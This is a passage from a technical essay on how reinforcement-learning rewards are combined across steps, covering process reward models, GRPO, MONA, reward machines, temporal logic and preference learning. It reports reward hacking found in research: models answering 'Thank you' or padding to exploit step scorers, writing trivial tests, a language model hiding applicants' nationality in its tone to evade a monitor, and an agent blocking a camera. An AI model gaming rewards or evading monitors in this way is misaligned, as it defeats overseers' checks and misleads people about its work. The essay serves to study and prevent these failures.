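$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, the three steps in our example get 0, 0 and −0.7, and filler steps scored at 0.8 add nothing to the total. But steps can now only lose reward, so an empty solution would get the highest possible total from the step scores. Only the reward for a correct answer encourages the model to write anything.

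The difference rule subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score. In a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The rewards in the example are then 0.1, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. The other scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but here the remaining term is the score of a step the model chose. For any step before the last, the rewards from that step onwards add up to its own score, so the scores of later steps no longer affect its credit.

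With both rules, the model solved 31.4 per cent of the problems, less than a percentage point above its result with the reward for correct answers alone. The rules prevented the damage, but the step scores added little for a model of this size. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists both rules as defences against repetition and padding.

### Taking the worst step

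People who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score, since one false step can ruin a proof. Cheng and colleagues noticed that training used a sum instead, and proposed training on the minimum too. They call their method PURE. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

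Every step up to the worst one shares its score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues reweight the scores so that their ordinary sum comes out close to the minimum:

$$r^*_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As $T$ approaches 0, the worst step keeps its full score and the others get 0. At $T = 0.1$, the value in their experiments, our three scores become 0.0003, 0.0007 and 0.0999, which add up to 0.101. Ten filler steps at 0.8 raise the total to 0.107, and a thousand would raise it to 0.43. The protection against filler is therefore approximate and depends on a small $T$ and a limit on solution length.

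Cheng and colleagues trained three base models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 8,000 of the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They trained each model in three ways: on step scores alone, on checked answers alone, and on step scores for every problem plus checked answers for a tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, in per cent.

| Base model | Untrained | Step scores (minimum) | Checked answers | Step scores and 10% checked answers |
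|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as checked answers, and on one benchmark they reached the same accuracy in about 30 per cent of the training steps. The mixture did best for all three models. Its best result was with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it beat checked answers by five points on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where it scored 82.5 per cent against 60. On the other four benchmarks the lead averages 0.6 points. Cheng and colleagues also report the score of the best saved version of each model, so a run that later collapsed can still have a good score.

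Adding the scores instead caused training to collapse at step 25, even with some checked answers in the mixture. By step 80 the average had fallen to about 30 per cent, well below the untrained model's. The model had learned to output only thinking steps, in which it discussed how to approach the problem without solving it.

One of their training examples shows how this happens. A response began with three thinking steps, which scored between 0.75 and 0.99, and continued with six solution steps, some of them wrong. Under summation, the thinking steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps got negative credit, including one that had scored 0.90. Training therefore made thinking steps more likely and solution steps less likely. Under the minimum, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the most negative credit, −0.32.

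Replacing the sum of step scores with the minimum removes the incentive to write too much but creates one to write too little. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, the model eventually began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. In the run they plot, this began at training step 270, when the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a polite remark can't take into account that no solution follows. If "Thank you" scores 0.9, it beats a full solution whose weakest step scores 0.7. A sum would usually give the full solution the higher score because it has more steps.

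In another failure, the model put its whole solution into a single, very long step. The baseline was an average per step, which penalised solutions with more steps even when their total scores were equal. Calculating the baseline per *token* (a word or part of a word) removed this bias. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, reports that other teams have also seen models add unnecessary steps or write extremely few.

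Checking answers for a tenth of the problems made training much more stable, because a reply of "Thank you" always fails the answer check. The model could still exploit the combined reward. In a run with doubled step scores, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions that ended with the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving these solutions no reward for the correct answer, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition detector missed.

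The minimum also fits only some kinds of work. A solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it has the same lowest score as one that never corrects it. For the research agent, the minimum is even worse than the sum, because the scattered run's worst hour scores 7 and the sustained run's worst hour scores 4.

### Scoring only the result

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided process reward models when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an early version, R1-Zero, learned from simple rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and every part of answer $i$ got the same credit:

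$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

This method is called *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). If correctness is the only reward and 4 of the 16 answers are right, every token in those four answers gets a score of 1.73 and every token in the other twelve gets −0.58. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

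DeepSeek gives three reasons for rejecting process reward models:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- A trained scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the training process.

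*DeepSeek-R1* reports no experiment showing that hacking is inevitable, but Cheng and colleagues saw it in every run that relied on step scores alone. DeepSeek accepts that process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers, and the evidence supports this. When the scorer from *Stop Summation* chose from 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it was right 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for the most common answer. The model that wrote those solutions had not been trained against the scorer, so it could not have learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

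Rewarding only the result penalizes sound steps when a later step is wrong, and gives bad reasoning full credit if it happens to reach the right answer. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, the model learns nothing about which was closest. The method also needs a result that someone can check. For general requests, DeepSeek used trained reward models, mostly to score whole answers. It used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

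### Approving each step without credit from later ones

If credit flows back from later steps, a model can learn to take an early step just because it makes a later score easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent chooses its action $a$ in situation $s$ to maximise

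$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The discount factor is 0, so any long-term planning has to come from the overseer.

The approval rewards a step for what it may lead to, but a myopic agent would still not get stuck on Marklund and colleagues' stepping stone. It compares only the next rewards, 50 for staying and 1,000 for moving to the goal, so it moves.

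Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model writes test cases for a program, then writes the program. It earns rewards for valid, correct tests and for code that passes them, but nobody checks whether the tests cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that bad code could pass. The MONA model earned a lower reward in training but wrote better programs, as measured by separate high-quality tests.
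- **Reviewing loans.** A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality, but the data are set up so that nationality perfectly predicts the right decision. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model did not do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.
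- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

All three environments were built to contain a multi-step hack, so they show that the method can work but not how often ordinary agents would need it. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each. The coding task's prompt described the model as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

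A drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. They think an agent trained with MONA would struggle to find such a move. In the box environment, adding noise to the approval meant the agent had to plan further ahead to perform well. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can still notice and fix most hacks. They did not measure how much it would reduce performance on ordinary tasks.

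MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. The coding model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. A scorer that gives filler 0.8 and an honest attempt 0.1 would still teach a model to write filler. The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model would make, the model went back to hiding the nationality. For the research agent, a reviewer who has read the agent's earlier work could approve of continuing with the same question and disapprove of dropping it, but would have to decide before knowing whether the question will produce useful results.

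### Agents that work over many turns

Language-model agents browse websites, run code and use other tools over dozens of turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers, up to July 2026, on how to assign credit to individual steps when training such agents. The usual reward is still a single score for the result, which methods such as GRPO apply equally to every step. Zhang notes that dozens of correct actions after a wrong tool call at turn 3 then each get the same penalty as the mistake.

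Many recent methods keep the score for the result and adjust the credit given to individual steps. *My FAULT* (2026) treats the final reward as the trusted signal and limits how much step credit can change it. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the step credit when differences in results seem to come from later events instead of the action itself. *HISR* (2026) scores segments of several turns, because judging single turns may be too fine-grained. Neither a plain sum of step scores nor their minimum has become standard for agents. The minimum would be a poor fit for many of these tasks because the agent can undo a mistake, for example by closing a cupboard it opened in error.

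Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, report some of the largest gains from adding step scores. A general-purpose model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities reads the log of a run and estimates whether each step made progress. If it gives a step probability $p$, the step's credit is

$$A + w\,\frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)}$$

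where $A$ is the credit for the result, $w$ is a weight, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all attempts at the same task. They tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The table gives success rates in per cent. GraphGPO is a method that already gives steps different credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same situations.

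| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with step scores | 90.0 | 72.2 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with step scores | 94.0 | 75.9 |

The step scores help most at the start of training. In the first round, every attempt failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks, so the results gave the agent no information about how to do those tasks, but the step scores could still differ between opening a fridge and doing nothing.

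As in MONA, each score affects only its own step. But the log also shows whether the run succeeded, and every step still receives credit for the result, so the method lacks MONA's protection against hacks that take several steps. Its purpose is to speed up learning.

Fan and colleagues also found that step scores can mislead a shopping agent. An untrained agent often chooses the wrong options and buys the wrong product, so those steps score low, while searching scores high. Comparing all steps with one average would teach the agent to browse more and buy less, even though it can only succeed by buying. On WebShop, they therefore compared each step only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another, and used the reward for the result to teach the agent when to browse and when to buy. When they replaced the scoring model with a hand-written rule, the agent exploited the rule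 by taking actions that didn't help with the task.

These results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters in two simulations where success is easy to check. The gains were also uneven. On household tasks with two objects, adding step scores to another method, GiGPO, lowered the success rate from 81.1 to 67.8 per cent. A higher success rate also doesn't show that the individual step scores are accurate. Zhang treats them as proxies until researchers check them, for example by returning to the same point in a run, taking a different action and comparing the results.

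## Writing a formula for the whole trajectory

A designer who can say what makes a whole run good can write those criteria as a formula that takes a trajectory and returns one number. Most such formulas become ordinary sums over steps once the description of the situation at each step includes the right record of the past. The designer still has to find out how large that record must be and which bad runs would score well.

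### Reward machines

Some goals require certain events to happen in a certain order. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes representing these goals with a reward machine, a diagram of a few states connected by arrows. After each action, a *labelling function* identifies which events from the designer's list have just happened. These events move the machine along its arrows, and the reward depends on the state it is in. In the paper's example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Picking up the coffee moves the machine from its first state to its second, and reaching the office earns a reward of 1 only if the machine is in the second state. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward.

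The rule "gather evidence, then conclude, and never conclude first" needs three states:

| Current state | If the agent gathers evidence | If the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Go to "evidence", reward 0 | Go to "finished", reward 0 |
| Evidence | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "finished", reward 1 |
| Finished | The run is over | The run is over |

The same conclusion earns a reward of 1 or 0 depending on what came before it, so the agent also has to see the machine's current state. Any standard algorithm can then train it, but the agent has more to learn. If there are two unfinished machine states, it has to learn about 2,000 combinations instead of 1,000 situations.

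Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the agent access to the machine's structure. An agent that concludes too early can then work out that the same action would have earned a reward of 1 in the "evidence" state, and learn from that imagined case as well as the real one. In their experiments, agents that used this structure needed less experience and learned better policies.

Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, but they cannot count without limit because they have a fixed number of states. A machine that requires one source needs only two more states to require three. However, no reward machine can check whether the agent found more sources for its conclusion than against it if there is no limit on the length of the run.

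An agent can exploit the labels. Suppose the "gathers evidence" label applies whenever the agent opens a document. One irrelevant page then moves the machine to the "evidence" state, and reading more never raises the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that opens one page and concludes earns 0.99, while one that reads twenty pages before concluding earns 0.82. Requiring three sources only makes the agent open three irrelevant pages. The machine enforces the order of events, but any check on the quality of the evidence has to be in the labelling function.

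### Goals in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* is a language for statements about sequences, which computer scientists first used to verify that systems behave correctly. It adds operators such as F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. If $e$ means that the agent has evidence and $c$ that it concludes, the same rule becomes

$$(\neg c \ \mathsf{U}\ e) \wedge \mathsf{F}\,c$$

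or "no conclusion until there is evidence, and eventually a conclusion". The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

Such goals are easy to write but can be impossible to learn reliably. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after limited experience in an unknown environment only if the formula is *finitary*. A formula is finitary if a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. "Evidence in each of the first two steps" is finitary, but "eventually a conclusion" is not, because a run without a conclusion might still reach one later.

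To see why, imagine an agent with two buttons. One button leads to the goal with a small probability $p$ at each press, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. Until the agent has seen one of these rare events, it can only guess which button is which. If it guesses right and keeps pressing, it will eventually reach the goal with probability 1, and if it guesses wrong, it never will. To keep its chance of failure below $\delta$, it needs at least

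$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

presses. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 1,600 presses if $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no number of presses is enough for a guarantee. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms in this environment, the experience they needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

A discounted sum avoids the problem by giving almost no weight to success that is likely to come very late. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, $p$ is one in a million and the discount factor is 0.99, even the right button is worth only about 0.0001, so a wrong guess lowers the expected sum very little. The objective is easier to learn because it no longer requires the agent to reach the goal.

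The designer can also make the goal learnable by adding a deadline, such as requiring a conclusion within 200 steps. If she knows the smallest probability in the environment, she can work out how much experience is enough. Other algorithms offer a best-effort guarantee, which may turn out to be empty, or replace the logic with a softer version. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, later showed that an objective is learnable if some procedure can compute closer and closer approximations of its value. They used this condition to prove that three objectives from earlier research are learnable.

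Agents can satisfy a logical formula without doing what the designer had in mind. If the formula requires a source for every claim, an agent that makes no claims satisfies it. A formula that requires a conclusion "eventually" doesn't penalize delay, so a conclusion after 10,000 steps scores as much as an immediate one. With a deadline of 200 steps, an agent can read one page, waste 198 steps, write a hasty conclusion and still get the full score.

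### Other ways to combine rewards

If the reward at each step is right but adding the rewards is wrong, the designer can combine them in another way. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, show how to turn any function $f$ of the rewards into an ordinary sum. Let $f_t$ be the value of $f$ for the rewards up to step $t$, and count it as 0 before the first step. Instead of the original reward, the agent receives the change in this value:

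$$r_t = f_t - f_{t-1}$$

These changes add up to the final value of $f$, by the same cancellation that turned a utility into a sum. Nägele and colleagues show how little memory many functions need. For a maximum, the agent only has to remember the highest reward so far, and each new reward counts only by the amount it exceeds that record. Rewards of 3, 5, 4 and 8 become 3, 2, 0 and 3, which sum to 8. For a minimum, the agent has to remember the lowest reward. For the mean divided by the standard deviation, it has to remember three numbers: the count of rewards, their mean and the mean of their squares. This is nearly as compact as Pitis's one number per objective. In the worst case, the agent has to keep the whole list of rewards.

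A two-step example from the paper shows why the agent needs access to this memory. In the first step, the agent receives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second, it can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. The objective is the lower of the two rewards.

| Policy | Average score after 1 | Average score after −1 | Overall average |
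|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Always risky | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Risky after 1, safe after −1 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.15 |

The best policy depends on the first reward. After a −1, the agent has nothing to gain from taking the risk, because the lower of the two rewards can't rise above −1. An earlier method that doesn't remember the first reward settles on the safe action and averages −0.5.

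Tang and colleagues leave the situation as it is and change what the agent predicts. For a maximum, the usual update $V(s) = r + \gamma V(s')$ becomes

$$m(s) = \max\big(r,\ \gamma\, m(s')\big)$$

For a mean, the agent predicts the sum and number of the rewards still to come, then divides the sum by the number. Three standard learning algorithms can do this with few changes. But a policy that sees only the original situation can't take the first reward into account, so it can't do better than −0.2 in the two-step example. Tang and colleagues leave a full study of environments with chance to future work. Their method also excludes the median, because no fixed-size summary can track it exactly.

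Both teams tested their methods on the same investment problem, in which an agent divides its money among 11 sectors of the American stock market. The objective was the *Sharpe ratio*, the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Nägele and colleagues compared the exact ratio with an older approximation that is a sum. The exact ratio did better in the training years (13.33 against 10.51) but not in later test years (0.51 against 0.53). The agents had overfitted to the training years. Tang and colleagues report 1.12 in the test years for their own method, 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method and 0.29 for the approximation. These averages come from five repetitions with standard deviations of about 0.8 to 1.2, and Tang and colleagues tuned the learning settings for this task, so we can't be confident that the method explains the lead.

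The results are clearer where the objective closely matches what the user wants. In a simulated moon landing, Nägele and colleagues penalised the spacecraft's highest speed and got a better trade-off between speed and landing than when they penalised the sum of squared speeds. They also trained agents to simplify diagrams of quantum processes, where only the best diagram found matters because the program can save it. Agents rewarded for the best diagram found needed about half as many training steps to reach the best performance as agents rewarded for total improvement, probably because they could make a diagram temporarily worse without losing reward. In runs of many hundreds of steps, however, learning started slowly, since an untrained agent mostly makes the diagram worse and almost every reward is 0.

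### What these combinations reward

An agent can exploit each way of combining rewards with a different shortcut. The table compares the sustained research run from the opening section with three worse runs. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the marks.

| Run | Hourly marks | Sum | Maximum | Minimum | Final mark | Mean ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 39 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 3.8 |
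| Spike | 1, 1, 10, 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cautious | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 31 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 13.9 |
| Staged | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10 | 15 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.7 |

Under the maximum, one brilliant hour makes up for five wasted ones. Under the minimum, the agent does best to avoid any hour that might go badly, including the difficult first hour of a new problem. If only the final mark counts, the agent can neglect the work and prepare an impressive last hour. The ratio rewards steady marks at almost any level. Marks of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3 get a ratio of 5.8, which is higher than the sustained run's.

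The sum ranks these four runs correctly, but it puts the scattered run, with its six 7s, ahead of the sustained one. Replacing the sum to fix that ranking could therefore create a worse problem. Scoring by the final mark is safest when a reliable check covers the whole product, as with a finished proof. Scoring by the best value reached is safe only if someone can save the result at that point, because an agent that repairs a machine and then breaks it again would keep its full score.

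Tang and colleagues saw several of these shortcuts in simulated robots:

- **Maximum.** The lunar lander fired its engines hard for a single high reward and often flew erratically. A one-legged robot, the Hopper, moved so aggressively that it lost its balance.
- **Minimum.** The Hopper's lowest reward usually came from the cost of moving its joints, so it stopped moving them and fell over. The lander, by contrast, made a careful descent.
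- **Sum minus variance.** The lander stayed in the air until the run ended. A landing brings a large reward and a crash a large penalty, so the agent avoided both.

Taking the minimum reward produced both careful landings and a robot that let itself fall, so a designer can't judge a rule for combining rewards without looking at the rewards. None of these rules can distinguish the sustained run from the third research agent's run, because both have the same marks.

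### Counting how often the agent visits each situation

*Convex reinforcement learning* replaces the fixed reward for each visit to a situation with a curved function of how often the agent visits each one. This can express goals such as exploring an environment evenly, matching the habits of a human expert or limiting risk. To explore evenly, for example, a designer can maximise the *entropy* of the frequencies,

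$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s) \log d(s)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in situation $s$. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal.

One way to train such an agent is to use the slope of the curve as an ordinary reward. For entropy, we can use $-\log d(s)$, so the agent gets 4.6 for each visit to a situation that takes up 1 per cent of its time and 0.7 for each visit to one that takes up half of it. After some training, the designer recalculates the frequencies and rewards, mixes the new policy with the old ones, and repeats. If the function has the right curvature, standard optimisation methods can solve the problem efficiently.

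De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024) point out in *Global Reinforcement Learning* that the method optimises frequencies averaged over endless experience, so the resulting policy can do arbitrarily badly in a single run of limited length. Suppose an agent should divide its time equally between two rooms and starts in one chosen at random. If it never leaves that room, it gets a perfect score because it spends half its time in each room on average across runs, even though it spends each run entirely in one room. The designer can instead score each run separately and average the scores, but optimising that average is intractable in general.

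Frequencies also don't capture how one step relates to another. Suppose good researchers spend 30 per cent of their time reading, 50 per cent running experiments and 20 per cent writing. An agent could match those shares exactly while running experiments that have nothing to do with its reading.

### Diminishing returns

De Santi and colleagues propose to score the set of steps in each run directly. Let $F(A)$ be the score of a set of steps $A$. Adding a step $v$ raises the score by

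$$F(v \mid A) = F(A \cup \{v\}) - F(A)$$

If this gain never grows as the set gets larger, $F$ is *submodular*, and the steps have diminishing returns. If the gain never shrinks, $F$ is *supermodular*, and the steps complement each other. For an ordinary sum, the gain stays the same.

Diminishing returns suit exploration and measurement, because a second reading from the same place usually adds less information than the first. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simple objective with this property, which scores the set of situations the agent visited and counts each only once. Under this objective, a boat that circles for powerups would gain nothing from its second lap.

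The required memory can become very large. To track which of 30 rooms still count as new, an agent needs a record with about a billion possible values, so researchers often settle for an approximate solution. In general, even finding a policy guaranteed to earn some fixed fraction of the best score is intractable. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), a survey, reports that algorithms can do this under additional assumptions.

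An agent can exploit diminishing returns by doing a little of everything. If reading about a new topic scores higher than going deeper into an old one, the agent will skim many topics. It may also produce trivial variations that the formula counts as new, such as the same experiment with slightly different settings.

### Complementary steps

De Santi and colleagues illustrate complementarity with an agent that designs molecules by choosing atoms, where certain combinations are worth more than their parts. One of their formulas for such cases also fits the research agent. Let $n_i$ be the number of hours it spends on question $i$:

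$$F = \sum_i n_i^{\beta}$$

| Run | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six questions for one hour each | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One question for six hours | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |

With an exponent of 1, the formula is a sum and the runs tie. An exponent below 1 gives diminishing returns and favours the scattered run, while an exponent above 1 makes the hours complementary and favours the sustained one. Of the formulas here, the version with an exponent above 1 comes closest to coherence of aims. If an agent's actions serve a connected set of purposes, each action makes the others more valuable, and supermodularity describes that kind of increase.

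The formula still leaves out much of what we mean by coherence. The designer has to say in advance which steps belong together. The formula then counts the hours spent on a question whether or not later hours use what earlier ones found, so six hours of repeating the same trivial experiment also score 36.

It also makes the agent reluctant to give up. After three hours on one question, a fourth hour adds 16 − 9 = 7, while the first hour on a new question adds 1. The agent would stay with a question even after learning that it has no answer. A smaller exponent would make switching more attractive, but it would also weaken the incentive to persist with a good question.

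Complementary steps are hard to learn because the early ones bring little reward. In the extreme case, which De Santi and colleagues call goal completion, the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it visits every situation on a list. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas and an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of finding each. It will find all five about once in 100,000 attempts, and every other attempt gets no reward, even one that finds four.

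In principle, the designer can make the reward Markov again by recording the hours spent on each question. There are only 924 possible records for six questions and six hours, but about $3 \times 10^{22}$ for 20 questions and 100 hours.

To avoid such a large record, De Santi and colleagues replace the true score with a sum that never exceeds it and equals it for the current run. They solve the resulting ordinary problem, build a new sum around the new run, and repeat. The method requires the designer to know how the environment works, and its guarantees depend on how far the score is from being additive.

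A method of this kind can get stuck. Suppose the exponent is 2 and the agent currently spends three hours on each of two questions, for a score of 18. One valid choice of sum gives a reward of 5 for each hour the agent spends as it does now and 1 for each hour it spends differently. These rewards come from the true formula, since removing one of three hours on a question loses 9 − 4 = 5, and an hour on its own is worth 1. The best plan under this sum is to change nothing, so the agent stays at 18 when it could score 36 by spending all six hours on one question.

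## Having people or models judge the whole trajectory

A reviewer who reads the sustained and scattered research runs side by side can tell which is better, even if she can't write a formula that separates them. When no formula captures the goal, a designer can use a *trajectory judge*, a person or model that reads a run and scores it or compares it with another. Training takes far more feedback than people have time to give, so the designer usually trains a model to predict people's judgements or has a language model judge instead. A judge can consider the order of the steps, whether the work was completed and whether its aims were coherent, but the agent's objective may still not reflect them, depending on how the training program uses the verdicts.

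### Comparing clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the version of this method that most later work follows. Contractors watched two clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A program then looked for a reward function $\hat{r}$ that would explain the choices, assuming that people prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

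$$\hat{P} = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observed and did at step $t$. If the rewards add up to 3 in the first clip and 2 in the second, people should choose the first about 73 per cent of the time. The agent learned to maximise the sum of these fitted rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning. This took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

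People judge a whole clip here, but the objective fitted to their judgments is additive, so it can fail to capture what they preferred. Suppose reviewers compare two-hour pieces of research in which each hour is spent on question X or question Y, and they always prefer XX and YY to XY and YX. If the reward for an hour depends only on that hour's work, XX and YY together earn as much as XY and YX together, so no rewards can rank both XX and YY above both XY and YX. If each comparison appears equally often, the best fit gives X and Y the same reward and predicts that reviewers will split evenly on every comparison, even though they all agreed. This is the same problem as in Abel and colleagues' entailment case, except that the reward is learned rather than written.

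The repair is again to let the reward depend on the past. Christiano and colleagues note that a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, could let the reward depend on everything the agent has observed. In their Atari experiments, the reward depended on the last four observations. If the research reward could depend on the previous hour's question, it could be higher for continuing with that question than for switching, which would fit all four preferences. The clips also have to be long enough for people to judge whether a research project is coherent, and two seconds is too short.

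Later methods often keep the sum. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares whole trajectories by how likely the agent's policy is to choose their actions. That likelihood is a product over steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people for their reasons as well as their choices, but its model still scores the clip by combining the rewards it predicts for each step. Either sum can reflect the past if the situation $s_t$ includes a record of it.

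### Whether people judge by summed reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested whether people's choices between clips follow the sum of rewards at all. Their alternative was *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In an environment without chance, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

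$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return available from situation $s$.

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and an agent starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will choose the first. Knox and colleagues also describe a car that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash and another that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. The speeding car has the higher total reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the clip of the car that escapes.

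People steered a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. After learning these values, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Knox and colleagues removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people. They measured each model's prediction error on choices they had not used to fit it. Guessing had an error of 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57, so regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them well. A model would get an error of 0.57 by assigning a probability of 57 per cent to every choice people actually made. The equivalent figure for summed reward is 54 per cent.

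Agents trained on small sets of choices reached near-optimal behaviour more often under the regret model than under the summed-reward model, while both models did well with large sets. The comparison included a second batch of choices that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, agents trained under the summed-reward model did worse than agents that moved at random.

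These results show that people consider where a clip leads. They don't show that people value order or coherence for its own sake, because the subjects had learned an additive payoff and judged how well the van pursued it. Regret is also additive, since the regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its steps. Replacing summed reward with regret gives a designer a better account of how people judge prospects, but still no way to represent coherence of aims.

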